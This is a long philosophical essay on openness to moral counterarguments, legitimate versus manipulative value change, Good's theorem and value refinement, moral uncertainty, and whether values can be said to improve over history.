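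This deals with Doug, but the encyclopedia describes some difficulties that remain. Kripke pointed out that a dogmatist could act while he still has the knowledge and avoid ever meeting the evidence, by refusing to open the book. Harman's explanation also doesn't stop a dogmatist from ignoring evidence that is too weak to destroy his knowledge. Suppose Ruth is 95 per cent sure of a principle and hears five independent objections, each twice as likely to come up if the principle is false. The first should lower her confidence to about 90 per cent, and all five together to about 37 per cent. If she dismisses each one as too weak to shake what she knows, she will still be 95 per cent sure after the fifth.

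Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects an earlier step, the claim that a person who knows that p can thereby know that all evidence against p is misleading. For example, Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realises that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the exam was off, she couldn't reasonably dismiss the report. So although she knows about the exam, she isn't now in a position to know that any such report would mislead her. If this is right, the quick-thinking dogmatist has no knowledge that would justify hiding from the evidence. However, if there is an exam, it seems to follow by simple logic that anyone who denies it is wrong. Simpson has to say that Elena can know there is an exam without being able to know what seems to follow from it, but this is easier to accept than dogmatism.

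None of this obliges anyone to keep inquiring forever. The statistician I. J. Good proved that gathering more evidence maximises expected value, but only if doing so takes almost no time or other resources. Reading a long defence of slavery takes several evenings, and a person who expects to learn nothing from it can leave it unread. She should not count it as refuted, though, and should be willing to reconsider if a friend whose judgement she respects tells her it contains something new.

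### The skilled persuader

Some people are so good at arguing that they can make almost anything seem true. Suppose such a person argues that Mei has no duties to strangers, and she can't find a mistake in the argument. If being open to counterarguments requires her to give up her commitment to strangers, then it seems that anyone clever enough could change her values.

In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) gives an extreme version of the problem. Hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation between people who disagree, but most people object to brainwashing. He asks what we should say if the conversation and the brainwashing were the same thing. People usually tell persuasion from manipulation by the method used, and here the method looks harmless.

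The definition of openness helps a little, because Mei wants to follow good arguments, and her failure to refute this one doesn't make it good. But the persuader has affected the judgement she would use to assess it. She does better to ask how likely he was to give her a convincing argument even if her value were sound. If he could have argued just as convincingly that she owes strangers everything she has, then being convinced is very weak evidence that he is right. She might ask him to try, take his argument to her old teacher, or wait a month and see whether it still seems good when he isn't there.

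This defence is dangerous because anyone can use it against any opponent. Tom could call Ruth a skilled persuader whenever she was winning. The encyclopedia's article on epistemic paradoxes describes an auditor who expects someone to show him a biased list of facts. He rightly ignores the list when it arrives, because he has evidence about how the other person chose the facts. He isn't relying on the empty point that evidence against a truth must mislead. Mei needs similar evidence before she discounts what she hears, such as the persuader's record of arguing for whatever pays him. Tom has no such evidence about Ruth, who has plainly changed her own life because of what she believes.

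### Conclusions that count against an argument

People sometimes reject an argument because its conclusion seems wrong. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a sixth, in for a routine operation, whose organs would save them all. Someone argues that a doctor should always do whatever saves the most lives, that killing the sixth patient would save the most lives, and that the surgeon should therefore kill him. Most people are more certain that killing him is wrong than they are of any general principle about saving lives, so they reject the principle.

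People can reject a premise of a valid argument because they doubt its conclusion without being closed-minded. If the premises of a valid argument are all true, the conclusion must be true as well, so nobody can consistently be more confident in all the premises together than in the conclusion. A woman who gives the surgeon's conclusion a 1 per cent chance of being right can give the two premises at most a 1 per cent chance of both being true. If she had thought each premise 90 per cent likely, that chance would have to be at least 80 per cent, so she has to change her mind about something. Validity doesn't determine whether she should revise the premises or the conclusion. If she revises the premises, she is treating the implausibility of the conclusion as evidence against them, as people do whenever they look for reflective equilibrium.

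People with terrible convictions can use the same reasoning. A slaveholder who was 99 per cent sure that owning people was permissible could, without any logical error, reject every argument for freeing them. But he had no good reason to be so sure. His upbringing would have made him confident whether or not slavery was acceptable, and the belief suited his income. So an open person can let a repugnant conclusion count heavily against an argument, but she must also be willing to question her confidence that the conclusion is wrong. It also helps if she can say which premise she now thinks is false, and whether she would have doubted it in a case where she had nothing at stake. The surgeon's critics can do this, since most of them already believed that doctors may not use one patient as a source of organs for others.

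### Which influences openness covers

A person can be open to changing their values in response to arguments without welcoming everything else that changes people's values. The researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change by how the change comes about. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures. She doesn't ask whether the new value is better than the old one, because the change also alters the standard the person would use to compare them.

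In two of Ammann's examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert, but he listens closely for several weeks and learns to love the music, much like Callard's student of classical music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members. Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each of them determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult's methods undermined her ability to leave. Legitimacy can come in degrees, and Ammann finds the case unclear when someone comes to love jazz through videos that a recommender system selected.

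This lets Mei say that she welcomes arguments she is free to put down, check with other people and come back to, but refuses influences that take this freedom away. It also explains what would be wrong with Armstrong's ten-minute conversation, which would take away her ability to want to leave even though she could walk out at any moment.

The criterion doesn't fit every case. Nobody can choose to stop being convinced halfway through a proof, so a person can control only whether she keeps examining an argument. Wilfred Owen could do little to slow or redirect what the war was doing to him, yet many people would say he learned something from it. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some changes that look good from every point of view, such as pressing a button that made everybody peaceful. She thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse outcomes, and she offers her account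 only as a starting point.

Legitimate change is also broader than openness to counterarguments. Daniel, for example, came to like jazz without anyone arguing him into it. A legitimate process can also leave a person with a worse value, as when someone freely reads a bad argument, thinks about it for weeks and fails to spot the mistake.

### Whether counterarguments change moral judgements

Psychologists have tested how people respond to arguments against their moral judgements, mostly with imaginary dilemmas. Corral and Rutchick (2023) recruited about 3,600 participants for the four online experiments in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, pulling a lever sends it onto another track, where it kills one person.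 In the "footbridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think it is permissible to pull the lever but not to push the man.

Some participants read a list of eight or nine arguments against the usual answer and ticked those they were considering. Everyone then rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). In the switch version, the counterarguments lowered approval of pulling the lever by at least a third of a standard deviation in every experiment, compared with people who saw no arguments. This is a small to moderate effect. In the footbridge version, the effect was reliable in only one of the four experiments. Corral and Rutchick suggest that the footbridge produces a stronger moral intuition, and that strong intuitions are harder to shift. They didn't vary the strength of the intuition directly,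 so other differences between the two stories could be responsible.

A pause alone had no effect, but people moved further when they waited two minutes after reading the counterarguments. In the last experiment, they rated pulling the lever 3.7 on average, compared with 4.3 for people who answered immediately after reading. When participants chose from a mixed list, they ticked more arguments for the usual answer than against it. Arguments for the usual answer didn't noticeably change anyone's rating. One explanation is that people had already thought of the reasons on their own side and hadn't looked for the others.

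These results show that counterarguments can change moral judgements, but they don't distinguish openness from being easily persuaded, because nobody varied how good the arguments were. Corral and Rutchick describe an earlier experiment by Paxton and colleagues (2012) that varied argument quality. Participants read about two siblings who have sex, together with either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. People who read the strong argument judged the siblings less harshly than people who read the weak one, but only if they had two minutes to think. This is closer to openness, since the better argument had the greater effect.

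In two experiments built around a moral dilemma, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) found that people also sometimes revised a moral belief when they saw that it conflicted with something else they believed. Reflection doesn't push people towards any one moral theory, though. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) describes three experiments in which people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules than people who responded intuitively. Thinking about reasons made no difference to how much they cared about consequences, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. These findings contrast with the common view that careful thinkers judge by consequences and that rules such as "do not kill" get their force from emotion.

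Outside such experiments, most small changes in moral judgement may have nothing to do with arguments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and 241 of them to do so a third time. Between the first two rounds, 49 per cent of ratings changed and 14 per cent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The surgeon's case was the most stable, with 8 per cent crossing over. People who changed once were more likely to change again, whereas changes made for reasons should have lasted. People who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only 16 to 19 per cent of the changes.

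So a different answer next week isn't good evidence of a different value. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) supports this with evidence that moral judgements can reverse completely when the task changes, perhaps because people sometimes construct them on the spot. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave their participants no arguments, so their study doesn't show that people ignore good ones. The trolley experiments measured ratings within minutes, so they can't show whether anyone's values were different a month later. They also don't show that the new judgements were better. An unusual opinion about trolleys can be as mistaken as a common one, though Corral and Rutchick sometimes describe the less typical answers as more objective.

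Research on actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for information that goes against one's beliefs and being willing to change them in response, comes closest to measuring the metapreference itself. Psychologists measure this kind of thinking with a questionnaire on which people rate their agreement with statements such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against conclusions they favor". *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) summarises earlier findings that high scorers evaluate arguments more objectively, seek more information before deciding and give better evidence for their views. They are also more likely to reject traditional moral values. These are correlations, so openness may have led people to give up traditional values, or people without such values may find it easier to be open.

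In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, scores on a short form of the questionnaire didn't predict whose judgements changed. If most of the changes weren't responses to reasons, an open-minded person had no particular cause to make them, so this result may not count against openness. The questionnaire also records what people think everyone should do, and someone can agree that people should consider opposing evidence without wanting it to change him. A better test would give high and low scorers the same strong and weak arguments against a value they live by. If the questionnaire measures openness, the strong arguments should move high scorers more than low scorers, and the weak ones should not.

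## Valuing uncertainty about one's own values

A person can be open to counterarguments without having any doubts, but Ruth does have doubts. She gave up pork because she thinks suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, and she now has some money to give away. She is 60 per cent confident that people should first put right the suffering they themselves cause, which favours a charity for farm animals. She is 40 per cent confident that it makes no difference who causes the suffering, which favours research on wild animals, because wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. She could take several attitudes to this doubt, and only some of them give her a reason to think further.

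### Four attitudes to doubt

- Being uncertain is just the state Ruth is in. It isn't a metapreference, since she might have no view about whether she ought to be uncertain.
- Tolerating uncertainty means putting up with it. Ruth would rather know the answer, but she doesn't seize on one to relieve her discomfort.
- Valuing uncertainty as a means is wanting to be in doubt because doubt leads to better choices. Ruth might think that she will look harder for reasons if she isn't sure.
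- Valuing uncertainty for its own sake is wanting to be in doubt even if it does nothing for one's choices, perhaps because it seems humble or honest.

Two imaginary offers help tell the last three apart. Suppose someone offers Ruth a pill that would make her certain of her present best guess without giving her any new reason to believe it. If she only tolerates her doubt, she might take the pill for relief. If she values doubt as a means, she will refuse, because the pill would stop her from looking for reasons. Now suppose someone offers her the correct answer free, with a full explanation. She will accept if she values doubt as a means, because she would no longer need it to find the answer. If she values doubt for its own sake, she has some reason to decline.

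Ruth can also be uncertain in more than one way. *Value uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses doubt about what a person actually values, which may differ from what she should value under the moral theory she accepts. Its writer roughly identifies as a classical utilitarian, but admits to valuing things besides the wellbeing of conscious beings. Ruth might likewise be sure of her principles but unsure how much she really cares about animals she will never see.

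### Good's theorem

One can value doubt as a means because someone who knows she is uncertain can learn more before she chooses. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this kind of learning is worthwhile under certain conditions. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had anticipated it in 1931.

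Good's theorem compares choosing now with making a free observation and then choosing. The expected utility of choosing after the observation is never lower, and it is higher if there is any chance that the observation will affect the choice. To see why, let e stand for a possible result of the observation, P(e) for its probability, and U(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. Then

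- choosing now is worth the maximum over a of Σ P(e) U(a | e);
- choosing afterwards is worth Σ P(e) × the maximum over a of U(a | e).

In both cases, Σ is the sum over all possible results. Someone who chooses now has to pick the same act for every result, whereas someone who waits can pick the best act for each. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes in the United States. If the government wants to maximize people's total after-tax income, choosing the best tax regime for each state separately does at least as well as choosing one regime for the whole country.

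The theorem is about what a person should expect, and any particular observation may still mislead her. It also depends on several conditions, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out with some odd examples:

- The observation is free. Ahmed and Salow stress that this excludes costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money.
- Making it doesn't change the options or the facts that matter to them. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
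- The person is certain that she will respond to the result correctly, both in what she believes and in what she then does. A prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he observes shouldn't want to observe anything. Nor should a compulsive loser, who believes the right things and then deliberately picks the worst option.
- She chooses by a decision theory like L. J. Savage's, which keeps acts separate from the states of the world that determine their results.

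Without such conditions, Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the claim that information never hurts is "clearly false". Wheeler describes a standard reply that in each apparent exception, the act of learning has a hidden drawback. That seems right about the match, since Costello learned it was dry by using it up.

Ahmed and Salow offer a counterexample that is harder to explain away. Suppose you glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. If it points at 53, a glance tells you only that the number is 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you become more confident that the number is even when it is odd. Likewise, if the number is even, you become more confident that it is odd. Now suppose you can bet on odd or on even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking you would buy neither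 bet, but if you look you will buy the losing one, so you do better not to look. The example assumes that people can't always tell exactly what they have learned, which philosophers dispute. But if that is ever true when people look at clocks, it is probably often true when they think about what they care about.

Ruth may inquire just by thinking, without observing anything. Skyrms shows that the theorem can cover thinking too, provided that she regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning. Her beliefs then satisfy a form of the Reflection Principle, which fails for the man who has eaten magic mushrooms. A person who expects her thinking to go wrong in the same way can't use the theorem to justify that thinking.

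### Refining a value

Good's theorem, in its usual form, is about learning facts while one's utilities stay fixed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends it to a person who is still working out what she values. The paper models value refinement, which is making one's existing values more exact, but not replacing those values with others.

Their framework is Jeffrey's decision theory in Ethan Bolker's mathematical form. Acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions, and any proposition can be divided into more specific ones. A proposition's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it could come true. Refining an option means dividing it into versions one hadn't considered and deciding how much each is worth.

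Suppose Ruth is considering a gift to the farm animal charity and notices that it could fund either a campaign to change the law or a sanctuary that rescues individual animals. She hasn't yet asked herself which matters more to her. She expects one to be worth 8 to her and the other 2, with each equally likely to be the better one. If she gives without deciding between them, the gift is worth 5 on average. If she thinks about it first, she can choose the one worth 8. Thinking therefore adds 3, even though it doesn't make either option better. London and Mohseni compare the unrefined option to a bundle that someone buys without knowing what is inside.

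Their single-agent theorem states the result generally. If a person refines one of the options she currently ranks highest, the expected utility of her best option afterwards is strictly greater than before. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The Refinement Reflection Principle. Let U₀(A) be the value she now gives to option A and U₁(A) the value she will give it after refining it. Then U₀(A) must equal the expected value of U₁(A). If Ruth expected a closer look to raise her opinion of the gift from 5 to 7, she should already value it at 7.
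- Refinement uncertainty. She must be genuinely unsure how the versions will compare, in a way that makes an exact tie between them infinitely unlikely. This is why her expected gain is strictly positive, and not just zero or more.

London and Mohseni also assume that deciding to refine is not itself evidence about anything relevant. They need an assumption like this because, as Skyrms explains, Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory, which judges an act by how good the news of having done it would be. In Newcomb's problem, a psychologist has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. If she lets you look inside the closed box first, you will take both boxes whatever you see, and people who take both usually find the closed box empty. Agreeing to look would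 therefore be bad news, so a follower of Jeffrey would refuse.

The theorem also requires that the person can choose between the versions. Ruth can decide whether to fund a campaign or a sanctuary, but not whether the campaign succeeds, so dividing her gift into "a campaign that works" and "a campaign that fails" wouldn't let her pick the better one.

Thinking takes time, so London and Mohseni add a result about when to stop. Suppose the time each refinement takes is worth the same amount, and each refinement is expected to add less than the one before. A person should then continue as long as the next refinement is expected to add more than that amount. For example, if successive refinements would add 2, 1 and 0.5, and the time for each is worth 0.6, she should stop after two, with a net gain of 1.8.

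The Refinement Reflection Principle also keeps the theorem from supporting every change of values. Gandhi knows that the pill would make him value killing much more than he does now, so his expected later valuation differs from his present one, and the theorem gives him no reason to take the pill. London and Mohseni distinguish their subject from the transformative experiences that Paul and Pettigrew discuss, because refinement makes what a person already endorses more precise. But their conclusion is sometimes broader. They recommend treating one's utility function as a set of "provisional hypotheses, open to disciplined revision". Revising a value can mean giving it up, and the theorem does not show that anyone should expect to gain from that.

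Refinement can sometimes settle a conflict between two values without deciding which matters more. Suppose a doctor has to choose between telling a patient a frightening diagnosis, which is honest, and concealing it, which seems kind. She may have no idea how much kindness to trade for a given amount of honesty, and some philosophers think that certain values, such as human dignity, should never be traded in this way. But if she divides "telling" into telling the patient abruptly in a corridor and telling him gently with his family there, she may find that the gentle version is both kinder and more honest than concealment, so she can choose it without weighing the two values. London and Mohseni prove only that this can happen when the person's own uncertainty allows for such an option. The gentle version won't always be kinder than concealment, because some patients would be happier not knowing,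 however gently they were told.

### Dividing an orange

In London and Mohseni's main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild and both claim it. Each can either agree to divide it or try to get all of it and risk getting nothing. At first they see no advantage in dividing it, because any extra piece for one is a loss for the other. Then they think about what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, to flavour her pastries. If he takes the fruit and she takes the rind, both do better than they expected to by sharing or fighting.

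Of the countless ways to divide an orange, most, such as top from bottom, would have been no use to them, and they found the useful one by asking what each of them cared about. Someone might object that they learned only that an orange has parts, and nothing about their values, since the arborist had wanted seeds all along. Whether we call this learning about values or about options, neither person had to start wanting something new.

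Suppose the arborist gives the fruit 9 points and the rind 1, and the baker gives the fruit 1 and the rind 9. Both get nothing if they fail to agree. If they cut the whole orange in half, each gets 5 points. If they separate the fruit from the rind, each gets 9. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. Separating the parts raises that product from 25 to 81. If both had given each part 5 points, separating the parts would have been no better than cutting the orange in half.

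Under London and Mohseni's bargaining theorem, when a single resource turns out to have two parts that can be divided separately, both bargainers should expect to gain if there is some chance that they care about the parts in different proportions. When the value of each part is proportional to how much of it a person gets, the product of the bargainers' utilities increases as their priorities diverge, and is greatest when each cares only about a different part.

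The claim that both parties gain is less secure than the claim that the product increases. The proof relies on the inference that neither party can do worse once more divisions are possible. But a product can increase while one of its factors falls, as when 5 × 5 becomes 4 × 9. This doesn't happen with the orange, but it can happen when the value of extra shares falls much faster for one party than for the other.

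Another of their theorems concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If one player refines an option, the payoffs usually no longer cancel out exactly, and she can choose whichever version suits her. London and Mohseni conclude that both players should expect to gain at the best equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player has reason to change alone. But they also calculate that the player who didn't refine the option has an expected gain of roughly zero at the equilibrium closest to the original one, so his benefit is doubtful. They accept that chess and poker stay zero-sum however carefully the players think, because the rules make them so. They also assume that the parties share the same beliefs about probabilities, which people in a real dispute often don't. A baker who learned how badly the arborist wanted the seeds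 might well demand something extra for them.

### Keeping options open

People who can't yet refine their values can sometimes postpone the choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later choose one option from it. Someone has a preference for flexibility if she considers every set at least as good as any smaller set it contains. She may also prefer two sets combined to either one alone.

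Suppose a man is choosing among three restaurants for Friday. One serves only lamb, one only lentils, and one both. He thinks he is equally likely to want either dish on Friday, and a meal is worth 10 to him if it is what he wants and 4 if it isn't. The first two restaurants are then worth an average of 7 each, and the third is worth 10. If he were sure he would want lamb, the third would be worth no more to him than the first. Kreps proved that if a person's choices among sets of options meet certain conditions, we can describe him as choosing as if he were uncertain about his future tastes.

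"As if" is important here because the man's choices don't reveal exactly what he is uncertain about. Adding lentils to a lamb menu is worth 3 to him if he has a 50 per cent chance of wanting them and would then gain 6, or if the chance is 10 per cent and the gain is 30. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) explains that standard models can't separate tastes from beliefs about tastes, and proposes separating them by observing how people's choices among menus vary with outside circumstances. Ahn and Sarver (2013) compare people's choice of menu with what they later choose from it, which can show whether someone foresaw her choices correctly or completely overlooked some of the tastes she turned out to have.

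Preferring flexibility is different from preferring to be uncertain. The man at the restaurant would be just as happy to know now what he will want on Friday. Preferring flexibility also makes sense only if one trusts one's later tastes. Parfit's nobleman wanted fewer options because he expected his middle-aged self to use the extra one to keep the land. Ruth could keep her money in the bank for a year, but she should do so only if she expects to choose better next year, and not just to become less generous.

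### A worked illustration

The calculation can include the danger that reflection will make a person's choices worse. Let option A be giving to the farm animal charity and option B be giving to research on wild animals. Suppose for illustration that A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that the right option has a value of 10 and the wrong one has a value of 0. A realist can take "right" to mean morally right, and an anti-realist can take it to mean what Ruth's idealised values favour.

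If Ruth acts now, she should choose A, which is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Suppose that reflection would reveal the right option and costs 1. It is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, so she should reflect. Now suppose that there is a probability q that reflection will corrupt her judgement and make her pick the wrong option. She might, for example, do her thinking among people who flatter her until she agrees with them. Reflection is then worth

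10(1 − q) − 1 = 9 − 10q.

This is more than 6 only when q is below 0.3. The limit changes with how confident she is to begin with:

| Confidence in A | Value of acting now | Reflection pays when q is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | below 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | below 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | below 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | never |

Corruption by reflection is worse for Ruth than bad advice. Suppose she pays an adviser who she knows is wrong with probability 0.5. She can ignore him and choose A, so she loses only his fee and is left with 5. If reflection corrupts her with the same probability, she won't know when to ignore the result, and she is left with 4. She resembles the prisoner with the worm in his brain, for whom Good's theorem fails. She will be pleased with her choice afterwards whether or not reflection corrupted her, so she has to estimate q before she starts reflecting.

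The illustration also shows how much doubt is worth as a means. If the pill had made Ruth certain of A, she would have seen no point in reflecting and would have given her money at once. On the evidence she actually has, giving at once has an expected value of 6 and reliable reflection has one of 9, so her doubt is worth 3. Doubt is useful to her only because she doesn't know the answer. If she had been certain because she already had conclusive reasons, she would have got 10 without needing to reflect.

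### Three objections

One worry is that valuing uncertainty gives people an excuse to do nothing. Ruth could wonder about wild animals for years and never give any money away. In the illustration, she would then get 0, when she could have expected 6 by acting on her best guess. Even perfectly reliable reflection gains her nothing if she needs four rounds to find the answer and each round subtracts 1. So someone who values doubt as a means has a reason to stop reflecting. An open-minded strategy for reflection also has to end in convictions eventually.

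Inaction isn't always neutral, either. If Tom keeps eating pork while he is undecided about it, he is acting on one of the two answers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that there are norms for deciding while uncertain. In their view, the right method depends on whether the moral theories a person finds plausible merely rank options or also measure how much better one is than another, and on whether we can compare those measurements across theories. Ruth assumes we can, because her calculation gives the right choice 10 points whichever view is true. Some philosophers reject this way of calculating. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* quotes Brian Weatherson's worry that some of its implications are so striking that people may treat them as refuting it, just as most people treat the surgeon's conclusion. If he is right, uncertain people still have to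 act, but they need a better method for deciding how.

Another objection is that some moral questions don't deserve an open mind. A decent person doesn't wonder whether she may torture a child for fun, and we would think worse of her if she did. The illustration partly supports this, since if Ruth is 99 per cent confident, acting now is worth 9.9 and reflection is worth at most 9. But this makes her firmness depend on what she would lose by reflecting, whereas the objector believes that she shouldn't be in doubt even if she would lose nothing. A better reply is that valuing doubt as a means doesn't require doubting everything. If no argument could reasonably change her mind about torture, she can expect to gain nothing from thinking about it, so not doing so is consistent with Good's theorem. She can still be unsure what else counts as cruelty, such as whether keeping a pig in a crate does,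 and refine her value in this way without questioning the value itself.

A problem with this reply is that a slaveholder who is completely certain of his values can use it too. By his own calculation he has nothing to learn, so the theorems give him no reason to reflect. They explain why existing doubts are worth pursuing, but they can't establish that anyone ought to have doubts.

The objection to valuing doubt for its own sake is that it gives a person a reason to avoid finding answers. Suppose being in doubt is worth d points to Ruth, apart from its effect on her choice. Acting now is then worth 6 + d, because she will still be in doubt afterwards, while reliable reflection is worth 9, because it removes the doubt. If d is greater than 3, she should refuse to reflect, and she will probably give her money to the wrong animals more often as a result.

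A defender could say that Ruth values inquiry or humility, but neither would give her a reason to want the doubt itself to last. If she values inquiry, she is like someone who loves crosswords. Such a person sensibly enjoys not knowing the solution while she tries to solve the puzzle, but she would be annoyed if someone stopped her from finishing, and she can start another puzzle when she has solved this one. A humble person can also accept an answer when she has good reason to, and remember that she might be wrong.

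Perhaps some people do value doubt itself, and a small d would do little harm, since it would matter only when the choice was already close. A large d is harder to defend in ethics, because other people or animals usually suffer from the mistakes. Ruth might enjoy an open question enough to give up three points for it, but the points here stand for how well she helps animals.

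## What would count as values getting better

Ruth thinks her values improved when she gave up pork, and Tom thinks they got worse. People can also ask whether a whole society's values have improved. Nearly everyone now believes that slavery is wrong, and most people regard its abolition as a clear case of moral progress. But they judge the change by the values they hold after it, and if history had gone differently and they held other values, they would probably approve of those instead.

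### The random walk

One argument shows how serious this difficulty is by supposing that values drift at random:

1. People judge how good past values were by how close those values were to their own.
2. If values drifted at random, more recent values would still tend to be closer to present ones.
3. So people would see the past steadily approaching their own values whether or not values had improved.
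4. So seeing this approach is no evidence that values have improved.

A critic of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, supported the second premise by simulating several random walks (paths of many steps in random directions) in spaces with many dimensions. Each dimension can represent a moral question, and each point a set of answers. A graph showed how far each path was, at every step, from the point it reached at step 10,000.

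A short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose every step has length 1 and a direction unrelated to the earlier steps. The average squared distance between the path at step t and its position at step 10,000 equals the number of steps still to come, so the typical distance is

√(10,000 − t).

| Step t | Typical distance from the values at step 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 87 |
| 5,000 | 71 |
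| 7,500 | 50 |
| 9,900 | 10 |

A historian at step 10,000 would see values moving toward hers throughout the past, fastest just before her own time. A historian at step 5,000 would have seen the same pattern leading up to her own values. Had she been able to look ahead, she would have seen values move a distance of 71 from hers by step 10,000, and would have called this a long decline.

Karnofsky's critic worries that the causes of moral change may not favour good values, though he doesn't think values really change at random. The argument doesn't show that values haven't improved. In a rough model that he admits he made up on the spot, opinions spread because they sound good, solve practical problems, make people happier or help believers have more children. If wealth makes it more important for an opinion to sound good, later values may be better in some ways and worse in others.

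### Looking for a direction

In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the simplest version of the argument. He points out that people don't assume their own values are the best possible, because they can imagine their descendants being more moral. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, so he can easily imagine a later civilisation that counts them as people and condemns his own for how it treated them. This weakens the first premise, but Yudkowsky accepts that it doesn't prove there has been any progress.

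Yudkowsky also considers defining moral progress as a particular trend, such as people helping one another more. By that definition, a world in which everyone spent all their time helping others would be the best possible, and it makes sense to doubt that. If progress means more democracy, we still have to explain how people who had never thought of democracy as an ideal came to adopt it. He wants evidence of a direction in how people acquire their ideals, and leaves open whether there is any.

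One of his readers proposed counting how often moral judgements had reversed over history, since a random walk should reverse more often than a trend. This could show that values had moved in a consistent direction, but not that the direction was good, because people could also become steadily crueller. Another reader wondered whether people now have fewer circular preferences, like those that a money pump exploits. We could check this without assuming that our own values are right, but perfectly consistent preferences would not make a slave society better.

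Karnofsky replied that he had never claimed today's society was morally better overall, only that some particular changes were progress, such as the growing acceptance of gay people. When he calls a change progress, he means that he endorses it and would like more changes of that kind. He doesn't think morality is objective. He asks what he would think if he had done things he expects to lead to progress, such as learning and reflecting more, but he doesn't plan to defer to whatever he happens to believe later.

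This reply has the advantage of judging a change in values by its content rather than its timing. Someone who condemns slavery can point to what it did to people, and this reason doesn't depend on living after abolition. The random-walk argument shows only that agreeing with one's own era is poor evidence of being right. Still, someone whose values had drifted at random could also sincerely endorse the changes, and would have reasons to offer.

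Karnofsky's critic was willing to call some past changes good, but he doubted that the processes behind them were reliable. People who adopt opinions because they sound kind may first come to accept gay people and later adopt other kind-sounding opinions that do harm. He said he would shift his views heavily towards the conclusions of a process he trusted, but he wasn't sure which processes deserved trust.

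### Direction and means

In another discussion, a sceptic said that he couldn't coherently express the idea that values are getting better. The researcher Paul Christiano asked him whether people can have preferences about how their values change. Someone might not want an enemy to change her values, but might be happy for them to change because she had thought for a long time and decided that something else mattered. Someone with such preferences can also think that some of the ways values changed in the past were good and others bad.

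The sceptic denied that people can have such preferences without having conflicting values. When people wish they ate less, he said, their minds want less food and their bodies want more. Someone else then pointed out that by "way" the sceptic meant the direction of a change, while Christiano meant the means. In this person's view, nobody can consistently want to move towards valuing fish more, since anyone who wholeheartedly wanted that would already be eating more fish. But a person can consistently want to eat whatever foods are recommended by good studies she hasn't seen yet.

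This is too strict about direction, since the student who is content to prefer late nights can still hope to outgrow them. But the distinction helps with the random-walk argument. People with preference-change preferences can judge any past change by whether they approve of how it came about, and not only by how close the result is to their own values.

If we judge a change in values by its direction, we need to know what the values should move towards, which might be the moral truth or whatever the people who change would endorse. If we judge it by how it happens, we need to know what makes a process of change good.

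### Closeness to the moral truth

On the first standard, abolition was progress because slavery had always been wrong and people came to see that it was. This is probably what most people mean when they call abolition progress. The standard also allows that a whole society could be getting worse without knowing it. It requires moral realism, because values can't get closer to moral truths if there are none.

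Some realists argue in the other direction, from progress to realism. The philosopher Michael Huemer points out that over the past three centuries or so, slavery, torture and war have declined and democracy has spread. He thinks these changes reflect a single coherent outlook, liberalism, and that part of the best explanation for them is that liberalism is correct. On his account, the least biased people in each generation noticed that some prejudices were arbitrary. These people tended to be influential, so their views spread.

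Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, objects that Huemer hasn't explained why these changes came so late, since people could reason, and influential people had argued against bias, long before then. Sauer prefers an explanation from cultural evolution, in which the medieval church's rules about marriage and the family broke up large kin groups, and over the centuries this made people more analytical and more willing to cooperate with strangers. This explanation doesn't mention moral facts, so if it is correct, the history of liberalism is weaker evidence for them, though they may still exist.

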